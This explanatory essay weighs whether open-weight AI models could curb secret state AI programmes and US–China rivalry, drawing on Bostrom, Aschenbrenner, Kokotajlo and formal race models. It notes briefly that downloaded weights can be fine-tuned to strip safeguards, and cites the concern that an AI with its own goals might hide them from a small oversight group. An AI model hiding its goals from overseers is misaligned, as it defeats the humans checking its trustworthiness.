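# Could open-weight AI reduce government secrecy and great-power competition, and at what risk?

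## What open-weight AI is and what the question asks

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and change it. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have all published open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own service or to selected partners, as OpenAI does with its leading ChatGPT models.

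Most of the debate over publishing model weights has been about innovation, market power and misuse. Some people also argue that if advanced AI is developed in public, and public models stay close to the best private ones, no government would gain much from a secret national programme, meaning a state effort to build or use advanced AI while hiding its existence, progress or purpose from rivals and the public. They think rival powers would then find it easier to cooperate. Critics think the harm from misuse would outweigh this benefit, and some doubt that the benefit exists.

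### What a person can do with downloaded weights

A language model converts text into numbers, combines these arithmetically with its weights through dozens of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than thirty people wrote with advice from experts nominated by over thirty countries and international bodies. The trained weights are stored as a file. The largest of the six models described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, has about 379 billion weights, which take up 758 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary one-terabyte drive.

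A customer of a hosted service sends requests to the developer's computers. The developer can read those requests, block some of them, alter the model or close the account. Commey (2026) writes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that hosting lets a provider monitor use and withdraw access, but can also expose customers' requests and the answers they receive to the provider. Someone who runs the weights on a private machine avoids both the supervision and the exposure.

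The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. This needs far less computing power than the original training. People use fine-tuning to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. It can also undo a model's safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. If a filter is separate code, the holder can delete it.

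The holder can also keep the model permanently. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers post most open models, can take down a page, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it cannot delete copies people have already stored or reposted. This permanence is attractive to a country that depends on foreign suppliers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open weights as a hedge against a foreign company or its government cutting off a hosted service. The hedge is imperfect. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, and the paper warns that a dependent ally could then find both of its options, hosted services and open weights, under one jurisdiction. Permanence also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw cannot fix every copy.

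A downloaded model still needs a computer that can run it, which normally means holding all its weights in fast memory. The smallest *K2-Horizon* model takes up 2.2 gigabytes and suits a phone. The next two, at 10 and 18 gigabytes, suit consumer hardware, while the largest needs a server with several specialised chips. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as the largest open-weight release up to late July 2026, with 2.8 trillion weights. For each fragment of text, K3 uses only 16 of its 896 internal "experts", about 104 billion weights in all. This greatly reduces the computation but barely reduces the memory needed, because the next fragment may need different experts. At half a byte per weight, the file is 1.4 terabytes. Thunder Compute, which rents out AI hardware, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerator chips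 for serving the model at scale.

So a ministry or a large company can run K3 in private, but a hobbyist would have to involve a third party by renting machines from a cloud provider. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that many would-be users also lack the data and computing power to retrain open models at scale. The largest releases are legally open to everyone, but the actors best placed to exploit them are those that already own data centres, including governments.

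### Open weights, open source, and openness about other things

Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source". Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more of open-source AI. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the training data where the developer cannot share it. *K2-Horizon* goes further and includes 21.6 terabytes of training data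 and 380 snapshots of the models at successive stages of training.

Few releases look like that. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to full publication without restrictions. Most models in the news are at the fifth level, where the weights are public but much of the rest is not. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders cannot reproduce such a model from scratch without the training code and data. A rival power that downloads an open-weight model can therefore learn a great deal about what it does, but much less about how its maker built it or what the maker is building next.

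AI developers can also be open about things other than weights. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and argued that these have different strategic effects. He thought openness about safety and goals was plausibly good, but that openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, might make an AI race closer. Publishing the weights of very expensive models was less of an issue then than it is now, so the paper's conclusions may not fully apply to open-weight releases.

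Later proposals include only some of these forms. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes publishing methods for making AI safe while keeping capabilities private. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recommends that the public should know what the latest systems can do. He presents this as a compromise that stops short of releasing weights and code. A government could adopt either policy without publishing any models, so open weights are one of several ways to reduce secrecy.

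### Three things a government may hide

A government may try to hide that an AI programme exists, but training a leading model takes a very large data centre, which is hard to conceal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify international AI agreements, finds that investigators can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. The study concludes that a site with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult to hide, though nobody could rule out a secret one with full confidence. A project inside an ordinary commercial data centre would be harder to spot. Open weights may make hiding easier, because a programme that starts from a downloaded model can skip the enormous first training run and so leaves fewer traces.

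A government may instead hide how capable its models are. Outsiders can test a model that a company sells, but not one that only its makers use, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that such a model may be more capable than anything on public release. Finding out about these models is difficult, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests hacking, spies, leaks and whistleblowers as ways to do it. Governments also keep their own measurements secret. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models, according to a summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). Anyone can learn from published weights that AI is at least that capable, but not how much more capable a state's secret models may be.

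Governments can also keep their use of a model secret. A rival may fully understand a model without knowing what an army or an intelligence agency does with it. The American national security memorandum on AI, also from June 2026, provides for a classified annex, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. Open weights are very well suited to this kind of secrecy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can run OpenAI's two open-weight models on classified networks with no outside connection, without any relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate. The supplier of a hosted model, by contrast, at least knows that it has a government customer.

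It also matters whom the government is keeping secrets from. Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If a state can hide a project from its own legislature but not from its rival, openness could do more for domestic oversight than for relations between the powers.

### The claim in five steps

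Great-power competition in AI is mainly between the United States and China, over military and intelligence uses, economic returns, and whose models the rest of the world adopts. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), which urges American investment in open models, cites estimates that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity and produced 59 significant models in 2025, against China's 35. But most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If open models do limit what the US government can gain from secrecy, that limit depends heavily on Chinese companies continuing to release them.

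The case for openness as a restraint on states runs as follows.

1. Open models keep pace with closed ones.
2. A secret lead is then small and short.
3. States have less reason to start a unilateral programme, or to hide one.
4. Rivals can inspect the same models.
5. Cooperation between them becomes easier.

The first step concerns the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Bengio and colleagues put this lag at under a year. The second step does not automatically follow from the first. Researchers measure the lag against closed models they can test, and a state's hidden model could be further ahead. A lead of a few months might also be enough if it let the state do something a rival could not reverse.

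An argument about theft shows the reasoning behind the third step most plainly. The Effective Altruism Forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* supposes that the loser of a race to build human-level AI can steal the winner's weights. Because the winner's lead would not last, winning is worth less and losing hurts less, so each side has a weaker incentive to race. Publishing the weights should affect the value of a lead in much the same way, with the large difference that everyone else gets them too.

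The fourth step is somewhat separate from the others. Two governments can study the same public model whether or not it is close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence, and CSET suggests that this could give all states a common and more transparent baseline for judging the technology. The chain therefore contains two arguments for the same conclusion, one about incentives and one about shared knowledge, and either could hold even if the other failed.

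On cooperation, Hedlin argues that if both countries build frontier open-weight models, their promises about safety will be comparable and so easier to exchange. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead bases the case for cooperation on the risks of open-weight models. These models cross borders, no single developer controls them, and nobody can monitor all their misuse, so managing the risk is an area of mutual interest for states.

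The opposing claim is that criminals and hostile states can get published weights as easily as anyone else, remove the safeguards, and use the model where no developer can see them. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, even if the developer misjudged what people could do with the model.

How much this matters depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. A well-funded intelligence service may have other routes to the same capability. It might steal a closed model, train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), or wait for a rival's release. A lone fraudster has fewer such routes. The same release could both weaken the case for a secret programme and help a ransomware gang.

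Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this argument. Comparisons of test scores are relevant to the first step, but only for models that outsiders can test. For the second and third steps, formal models of races show what a rational competitor would do as a lead shrinks or becomes visible. Their results depend on what the modeller assumes about how much each side fears the other's victory. The history of nuclear weapons and cryptography helps with the last three steps because it includes cases of states hiding, sharing and negotiating over dangerous technology. Cryptography is the closer match because software, like model weights, is much easier to copy than a warhead. Records of who uses open models can show whether rivals work with the same systems, and they occasionally reveal a use that a government would have preferred to hide. The opposing claim can be checked against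 controlled misuse tests, which show what a model lets people do under set conditions, and incident reports, which cover attacks that victims have noticed.

The only direct evidence on the third and fifth steps is how the US and Chinese governments have behaved. It is hard to interpret because much else changed between the two countries while open models improved. Also, a government that had dropped its plans for a secret programme would leave much the same public record as one that had started the programme.

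## The arguments for and against openness as a restraint on states

In a 2016 technical report, published in *Global Policy* the following year, Bostrom examined how openness would affect a race for advanced AI. The report predates large language models, and by openness he mainly meant releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. He judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design an AI system that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever holds such a system to use it for the common good. The idea that openness could restrain states belongs to the political problem, but Bostrom's main worry was that openness would make the control problem worse.

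### What a narrower lead does

If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months building and testing controls for a very capable new system, but one with a one-month lead would fall behind a less careful rival if it did so. Safety measures that reduce performance also require a long lead. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer far ahead of its rivals could use without losing its lead. Having more developers close to the leader also makes it more likely that at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

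This is a problem for the case for openness, whose second step is that a secret lead will be small and short. A short lead makes a secret programme less attractive, but it also takes away the time a careful leader would need.

Bostrom thought a closer AI race would have both good and bad effects on the political problem. It makes it less likely that one small group captures the benefits of advanced AI, and preventing this was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. It also makes a "singleton" less likely, his term for a world order with a single coordinated decision-making agency at the top, which could be a tyranny or a well-run federation. He thought losing the chance of a singleton might be catastrophic, because if some future weapon is much easier to use than to defend against, safety depends on every independent power holding back. For someone trying to minimise the risk of human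 extinction or permanent collapse, he judged the political effects of a closer race to be negative overall. That judgement seems less secure than the one about pausing, because it assumes that a few powers would coordinate better than many, when they might instead fight over who comes first.

Openness also reduces the advantage of large projects, which matters because national projects are large. In Bostrom's toy model, building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. In y years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and a group of n researchers finds it with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). A closed project has to find all k ideas itself, so the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the individual. If ry = 0.1 and the group has ten researchers, it is 6.6 times as likely to succeed when one idea is needed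 and about 13,000 times as likely when five are. If everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing, the group is again 6.6 times as likely to succeed.

Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out hardware. If computing power is the scarce input, the richest governments and companies stay ahead even when ideas are shared. The cost of training a leading AI system in 2026 suggests that hardware matters a great deal, although better algorithms keep reducing how much computing power a developer needs.

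He also asked whether openness would lead governments to take over AI projects. Nationalisation becomes more likely when developers reveal what their systems can do, because a government can then see when it needs to step in. Publishing science and code spreads development across companies and countries, which leaves any one government less to seize. Open weights probably have some of both effects, since they show what a model can do and also make it available to everyone.

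Openness might still help rivals cooperate. Developers who expect to share the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. This depends on their believing the sharing will continue, but a developer could publish while little is at stake and stop once its systems become powerful. Bostrom notes that stopping then would avoid much of the danger, but that a reversible policy of openness is not a credible promise to share later.

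Companies have already behaved in roughly this way. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open language model in half a decade, then two days later released GPT-5, a stronger closed model. Meta, long a champion of open frontier models, delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep later ones closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of openness, criticises the two firms for converging on a strategy of releasing open models behind the frontier and keeping their frontier models closed. Developers do not have to publish the weights of their next models, which are the ones a government considering a secret programme will mostly care about.

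### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought safety required a lead, and concluded that the US government should hold it. In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. He expected the government to work with AI companies much as the Defense Department works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

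He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also defended it. He thought a private company probably could not protect its weights against an all-out Chinese effort to steal them. He also thought elected governments, not company executives, should command a decisive weapon. Finally, he wanted a protected lead so that the leader could give up some of it for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months when test results looked worrying. Competing start-ups would find such a delay hard.

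Aschenbrenner also proposed a form of cooperation. Once ahead in AI, the United States and its allies would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack them with the technology. In return, those countries would give up their own AI projects. He modelled this on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. But a rival would have to trust the country that had just beaten it, and would have a strong incentive to race hard before the offer came.

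He dealt with open source in a footnote, where he wrote that publishing everything would give the Chinese government American superintelligence for free, and that China could then build more data centres and use it with less caution. Rogue states and terrorists would get it too. He also thought people overrated the issue, because rising costs would leave two or three leading players, with open models a couple of years behind. So far the lag has been shorter than that. His worry about who else gets the weights applies whatever the lag, but a shorter lag makes it more pressing.

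### The case that secrecy fails

Daniel Kokotajlo used to think openness would be bad because it would intensify the race, but he explains in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* why he changed his mind. Writing in April 2025, he guessed that the public typically heard about a leading company's new capability three to nine months after the company first had it. He expected the gap to grow as companies approached AGI and used it to build still better systems. He argues that in a secret project, a few dozen people would decide whether the AI was trustworthy, and all of them would have reasons to conclude that it was. An AI with goals of its own might hide them from this group, and even if the AI were trustworthy, a tiny group would hold unprecedented power.

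He expects China's government to find out anyway, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project. He also no longer thinks announcing progress makes rivals speed up, because he expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless.

That belief undercuts the hope that openness will calm the rivalry. If rivals will race at full speed whatever they learn, more information will not slow them down. Kokotajlo seems to accept this, since he thinks a serious slowdown would take international coordination. The openness he wants would let many more people check the companies' work. Companies would publish their best internal test scores, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models used inside the company, and maintain a public document explaining why they believe their systems are safe. He concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner. Test scores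 and access for thousands of people could also show competitors which lines of research are working, though it is hard to say how much that would speed them up.

### Publishing safety methods and keeping capabilities private

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes another kind of partial openness, which keeps capabilities research private but publishes research on alignment, or getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. Suppose American researchers find a better way to detect deceptive answers from a model. If the government classifies the method, Chinese systems stay as dangerous as before, and an accident with one of them could hurt Americans too. If the government publishes it, both countries become safer, and the United States gives up little because the method does not help anyone train a larger model.

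Bostrom supported this kind of openness as long as it did not lead to other kinds. He suspected that outsiders would contribute more to safety than to performance. Developers get plenty of feedback on whether a system works and much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety.

The essay acknowledges that alignment methods are hard to separate from methods that improve capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both safer and more useful. The essay proposes redacting the details that help with capability and otherwise accepting a small loss. But the loss might not be small for an army, because a commander has far more use for a model that reliably follows instructions. The essay therefore goes too far in claiming that alignment methods do not help win wars. Test suites and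 tools for examining a model's internal workings are easier to separate from capability.

The essay acknowledges that no state agency would do this voluntarily, so it relies on legislatures to compel publication and on inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Even with full compliance, a rival would learn how a state makes its systems safe, but little about how powerful they are or what the state wants them for. The policy would reduce the risk of accidents but leave most of the secrecy in place.

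Bostrom also wanted openness about goals, since competitors who expect to gain from each other's success have less reason to cut corners. But a government can easily announce peaceful goals without meaning them. Bostrom suggested backing such statements with joint research ventures and cross-holdings of stock, which are much easier to arrange between companies than between the US and Chinese governments.

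### The industry letter of July 2026

The most prominent recent defence of open weights barely touches on state secrecy. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies issued an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. It had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that developers cannot control weights after release, but say that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'.

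The letter's signatories present openness as a way for America to stay ahead. They do not claim that it would make governments less secretive or help rivals cooperate. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter does not mention China.

Many of the signatories also stand to gain. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips open models run on, and that Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, would benefit from cheaper ones. OpenAI may simply not want the government deciding which models companies can offer. OpenAI and Google signed only after abstaining, and both keep their best models closed. Their signatures show that they oppose a ban but do not suggest that they would publish their own frontier models.

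Anthropic, which also sells access to closed models, did not sign. White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei denied this in a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, and said the company had never advocated a ban. He also wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry. That danger is the same whether or not Chinese companies publish other models.

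Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came closer to a political argument in August when he called, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, for "balance of power as the foundation of safety", with superintelligence available to everyone. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that this turns AI safety into a question of who holds power and neglects whether anyone can control the systems. Bostrom had anticipated this problem, arguing that AI systems built from the same published template may all contain the same flaw, which would make them poor checks on one another.

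David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that the balance would be stable. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he notes that it took a lot of work to find a stable nuclear strategy for two main players, and asks how anyone would find one for 8.3 billion. He adds that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from the scheme, which suggests limited confidence in it. Wroe's objection is strongest against a balance among individuals, because two governments with the same public model are closer to the Cold War case.

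### Whether a state needs to own the technology

Aschenbrenner's forecast relies on a comparison with the atomic bomb. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) rejects this comparison. Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, were responding to a commission that had recommended a Manhattan-style AGI programme to Congress in November 2024. They think AGI will be a general-purpose technology, and that the country that applies it most widely will gain more than the country that invents it. They prefer the model of the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian-led and cost about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project, equivalent to roughly $100 billion a year today. They warn that a secret military project could start a militarised race that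 the United States might lose, because China can build power stations and data centres very quickly.

States build most military technology by buying inputs from an open industrial base and keeping the last few steps secret. A bomber depends on electricity, steel and jet engines, yet the United States kept its bomber designs secret without taking over the electricity industry. An army could do the same with AI by downloading a general model and hiding the data, tools and plans that it adds.

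The analogy with electricity is weaker in one respect, because nobody can steal an electricity industry, but a spy who copies a model's weights gets the entire capability, as long as his government has the chips to run it. A state might therefore decide that it has to guard the general model as well. Whether it does depends on how much of the military value comes from the model rather than from what the army adds.

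If most of the value is in what is added to an open model, governments have little reason to nationalise AI. But they can still keep those additions secret, and an open model makes it cheaper for them to do so.

### An open base with a secret addition

The most serious objection to the whole chain of reasoning is that a state can take the best open model as a free base, train it further on classified data with its own computers, and tell nobody. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever raised a related concern early on, that open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with overwhelming hardware to build an unsafe AI (quoted in Willison, 2024).

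This could reverse the third step, which holds that openness gives states less reason to start a secret programme. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a government values a secret lead at 6, a base model costs 10 to build, and the secret addition costs 2. The programme would cost 12 without an open model, which is more than the lead is worth, but only 2 with one. The rival can do the same calculation. If it also spends 2 and ends up with a similar addition, neither side has a lead and both have wasted their money. But neither can see whether the other has stopped, so both carry on.

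A good open model reduces a company's profit from building a closed one, because few customers will pay much for a private model that is only slightly better than a free one. A government seeking a military advantage has no customers to lose, so it cares instead whether its lead over its rival is large enough to use militarily.

The objection is therefore decisive when a modest addition to a shared model gives one state a usable lead. That addition could be computing power. The United States has much more of it than China, so it could run far more copies of the model or train it much further. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a state could also use classified data, which is much easier to hide, and training on it may take only modest computing power. This data could include extensive records of the state's own past cyber operations or years of recordings of foreign submarines, which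 only states have. Even a brief lead could be enough for a cyberattack on a rival's command systems, because the attack might need to work only once. If the addition made the model good enough to speed up AI research, a lead of a few weeks could grow.

In other uses, secret further training adds little. A public model may already do nearly everything an army wants in translation or routine logistics, and the rival has the same model. Rapid progress in open models also makes some secret work less valuable, because a state that spends a year on further training of one open model may find that the next free release is better. This effect is limited, since the state keeps its classified data and can train each new release on it at fairly low cost.

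Advocates of openness can reply that states will add secret data to whatever models they have, open or closed. If the best models are closed, a state with privileged access to them has both a base model that its rival lacks and its own secret data. Open models can remove the first advantage. They also let the rival study the base model and prepare for systems built on it, since a model trained further from public weights probably keeps many of the original's weaknesses.

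The reply is persuasive for a state that would otherwise lead with closed models, currently the United States. It does not work for a state that could never have built the base model itself, because an open release adds to what that state can do in secret. Even the United States loses the advantage of a better base model only if open models fully catch up. While they trail by some months, it can have both a better base and a secret addition, and a government that planned to act within those months would not be deterred by the lead being short.

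## Race models in which rivals can see each other's progress

A government with a short lead may behave differently depending on whether it knows the lead is short. In the mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams competing to build the first powerful AI took the fewest risks when no team knew its own or its rivals' capabilities. This result counts against the hope that openness will calm a race. Later models, which add luck or let rivals respond to each other, give more favorable results for visibility, but only under certain conditions.

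### How the basic model works

Each of n teams has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom makes up for a difference in skill if μ is 10 but can put the weakest team ahead of the strongest if μ is 0.5.

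A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore what a team loses when a rival wins safely, divided by what it loses in a disaster. So a government that thinks an AI disaster could kill everyone has a low e even towards a rival it detests.

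Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium at three levels of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The team gets s if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival does, so winning is worth se more than losing, and the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en).

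If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take fewer precautions than stronger ones, because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the only capability difference that matters is the gap Δ between the top two. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e measures how much a team minds losing to its rival. These values are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. A leader with a very small lead therefore takes almost no precautions.

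Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster.

| What teams know | When | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ < en | 1 − μ/(en) |
| No capabilities | μ ≥ en | 0 |
| Only their own | μ < en − e + 1 | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Only their own | μ ≥ en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)μ^n] |
| All capabilities | μ < e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] |
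| All capabilities | μ ≥ e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)^(n+1) / [e(n + 1)μ^n] |

### Two worked cases

Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) are in a race where skill matters a good deal (μ = 2). If neither knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a safety level of s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1 and the risk is 0. If each knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/2. The stronger rival's capability averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1, and the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. Visibility raises the risk here because the lead is smaller than 1 three times out of four, and the leader then chooses less than full safety however capable it is.

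When rivals are milder (e = 0.5) and cutting corners matters more than skill (μ = 0.5), teams with no information each choose s = 0.5, and the risk is 1/2. With private information, each chooses s = x/1.5. Even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety of only 1/3, because it cannot tell how far ahead it is, and the overall risk is 7/9. With public information, the leader's safety is twice its lead. The lead averages 1/6, so safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. Public information is safer than private information in this race because a team with a clear lead can see that it has room to be careful.

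The same formulas give the risks for a race with very low enmity and for one with five teams.

| Race | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest throughout, but a government usually knows a fair amount about its own programme, so private and public knowledge are the useful cases to compare. With two teams and μ = 2, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity is above about 0.29, and safer below that. Armstrong and colleagues explain that public knowledge is more dangerous when capability matters a lot because a reckless winner can emerge whenever the top two teams are close in capability. With private knowledge, that can happen only if every team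 has low capability, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when knowledge is private and μ is high, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. The number of teams matters for open weights because a free model may bring more countries and companies into the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that consolidation among AI firms can improve welfare in some environments.

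### Adding luck

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. In their model of two states, state i has performance kᵢ, which is again capability minus safety, and it beats state j with probability

exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)].

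Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the model becomes the same as Armstrong's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that having no information is never riskier than having private information, and that in both cases risk, unless it is zero, rises with decisiveness (m). For public information, they prove only that risk is higher when m is extremely large than when it is close to zero. Whether public information is safer than private depends on m. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer up to about m = 6 and more dangerous above it. The extra risk from public information eventually fades as m increases further. Armstrong's formulas, which apply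 as m grows without limit, put the risk at about 49.5% for both public and private information at these values.

Seeing each other's progress can make rivals more careful or less. If they find they are far apart, the laggard gains little by cutting safety and the leader doesn't need to. If they find they are close, both may cut safety to get ahead. When two states are level, giving up 0.01 of safety raises a state's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points if luck matters little (m = 20), but by only half a point if it matters more (m = 2). Close rivals therefore become much more careful as luck matters more. When each state knows only its own progress, safety improves more slowly with luck, because much of the danger comes from weak states that expect to be behind.

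Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states' beliefs about it probably depend on how quickly they expect research to progress. In 2023 the researchers could cite experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Many people in government and industry now expect it much sooner. By this rough measure, that makes the race more decisive and makes it more dangerous for rivals to see each other's progress.

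*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches compatible results with a model in which two states can only race or pause. In this model, racing is hardest to avoid when the states are nearly level. Uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions.

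### The historical examples

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information.

The paper's example of a large gap with private information is the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and in 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. The paper argues that if the Soviet Union had been far ahead and had proved it, the United States might not have raced. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. Under the model, we would expect it to have relaxed at that point.

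The space race is the paper's example of a race with a small gap between rivals and public information. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Four months later, the United States launched its own satellite. This is good evidence that a public success can speed up a rival, but weaker evidence about safety, the model's subject.

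The other two cases are less convincing. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, but it was so far behind the superpowers that it is an odd example of a small gap. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states such as Argentina and Brazil have stayed out of a race they would visibly lose. They also gained access to civilian nuclear technology and avoided international retaliation, either of which might explain their restraint.

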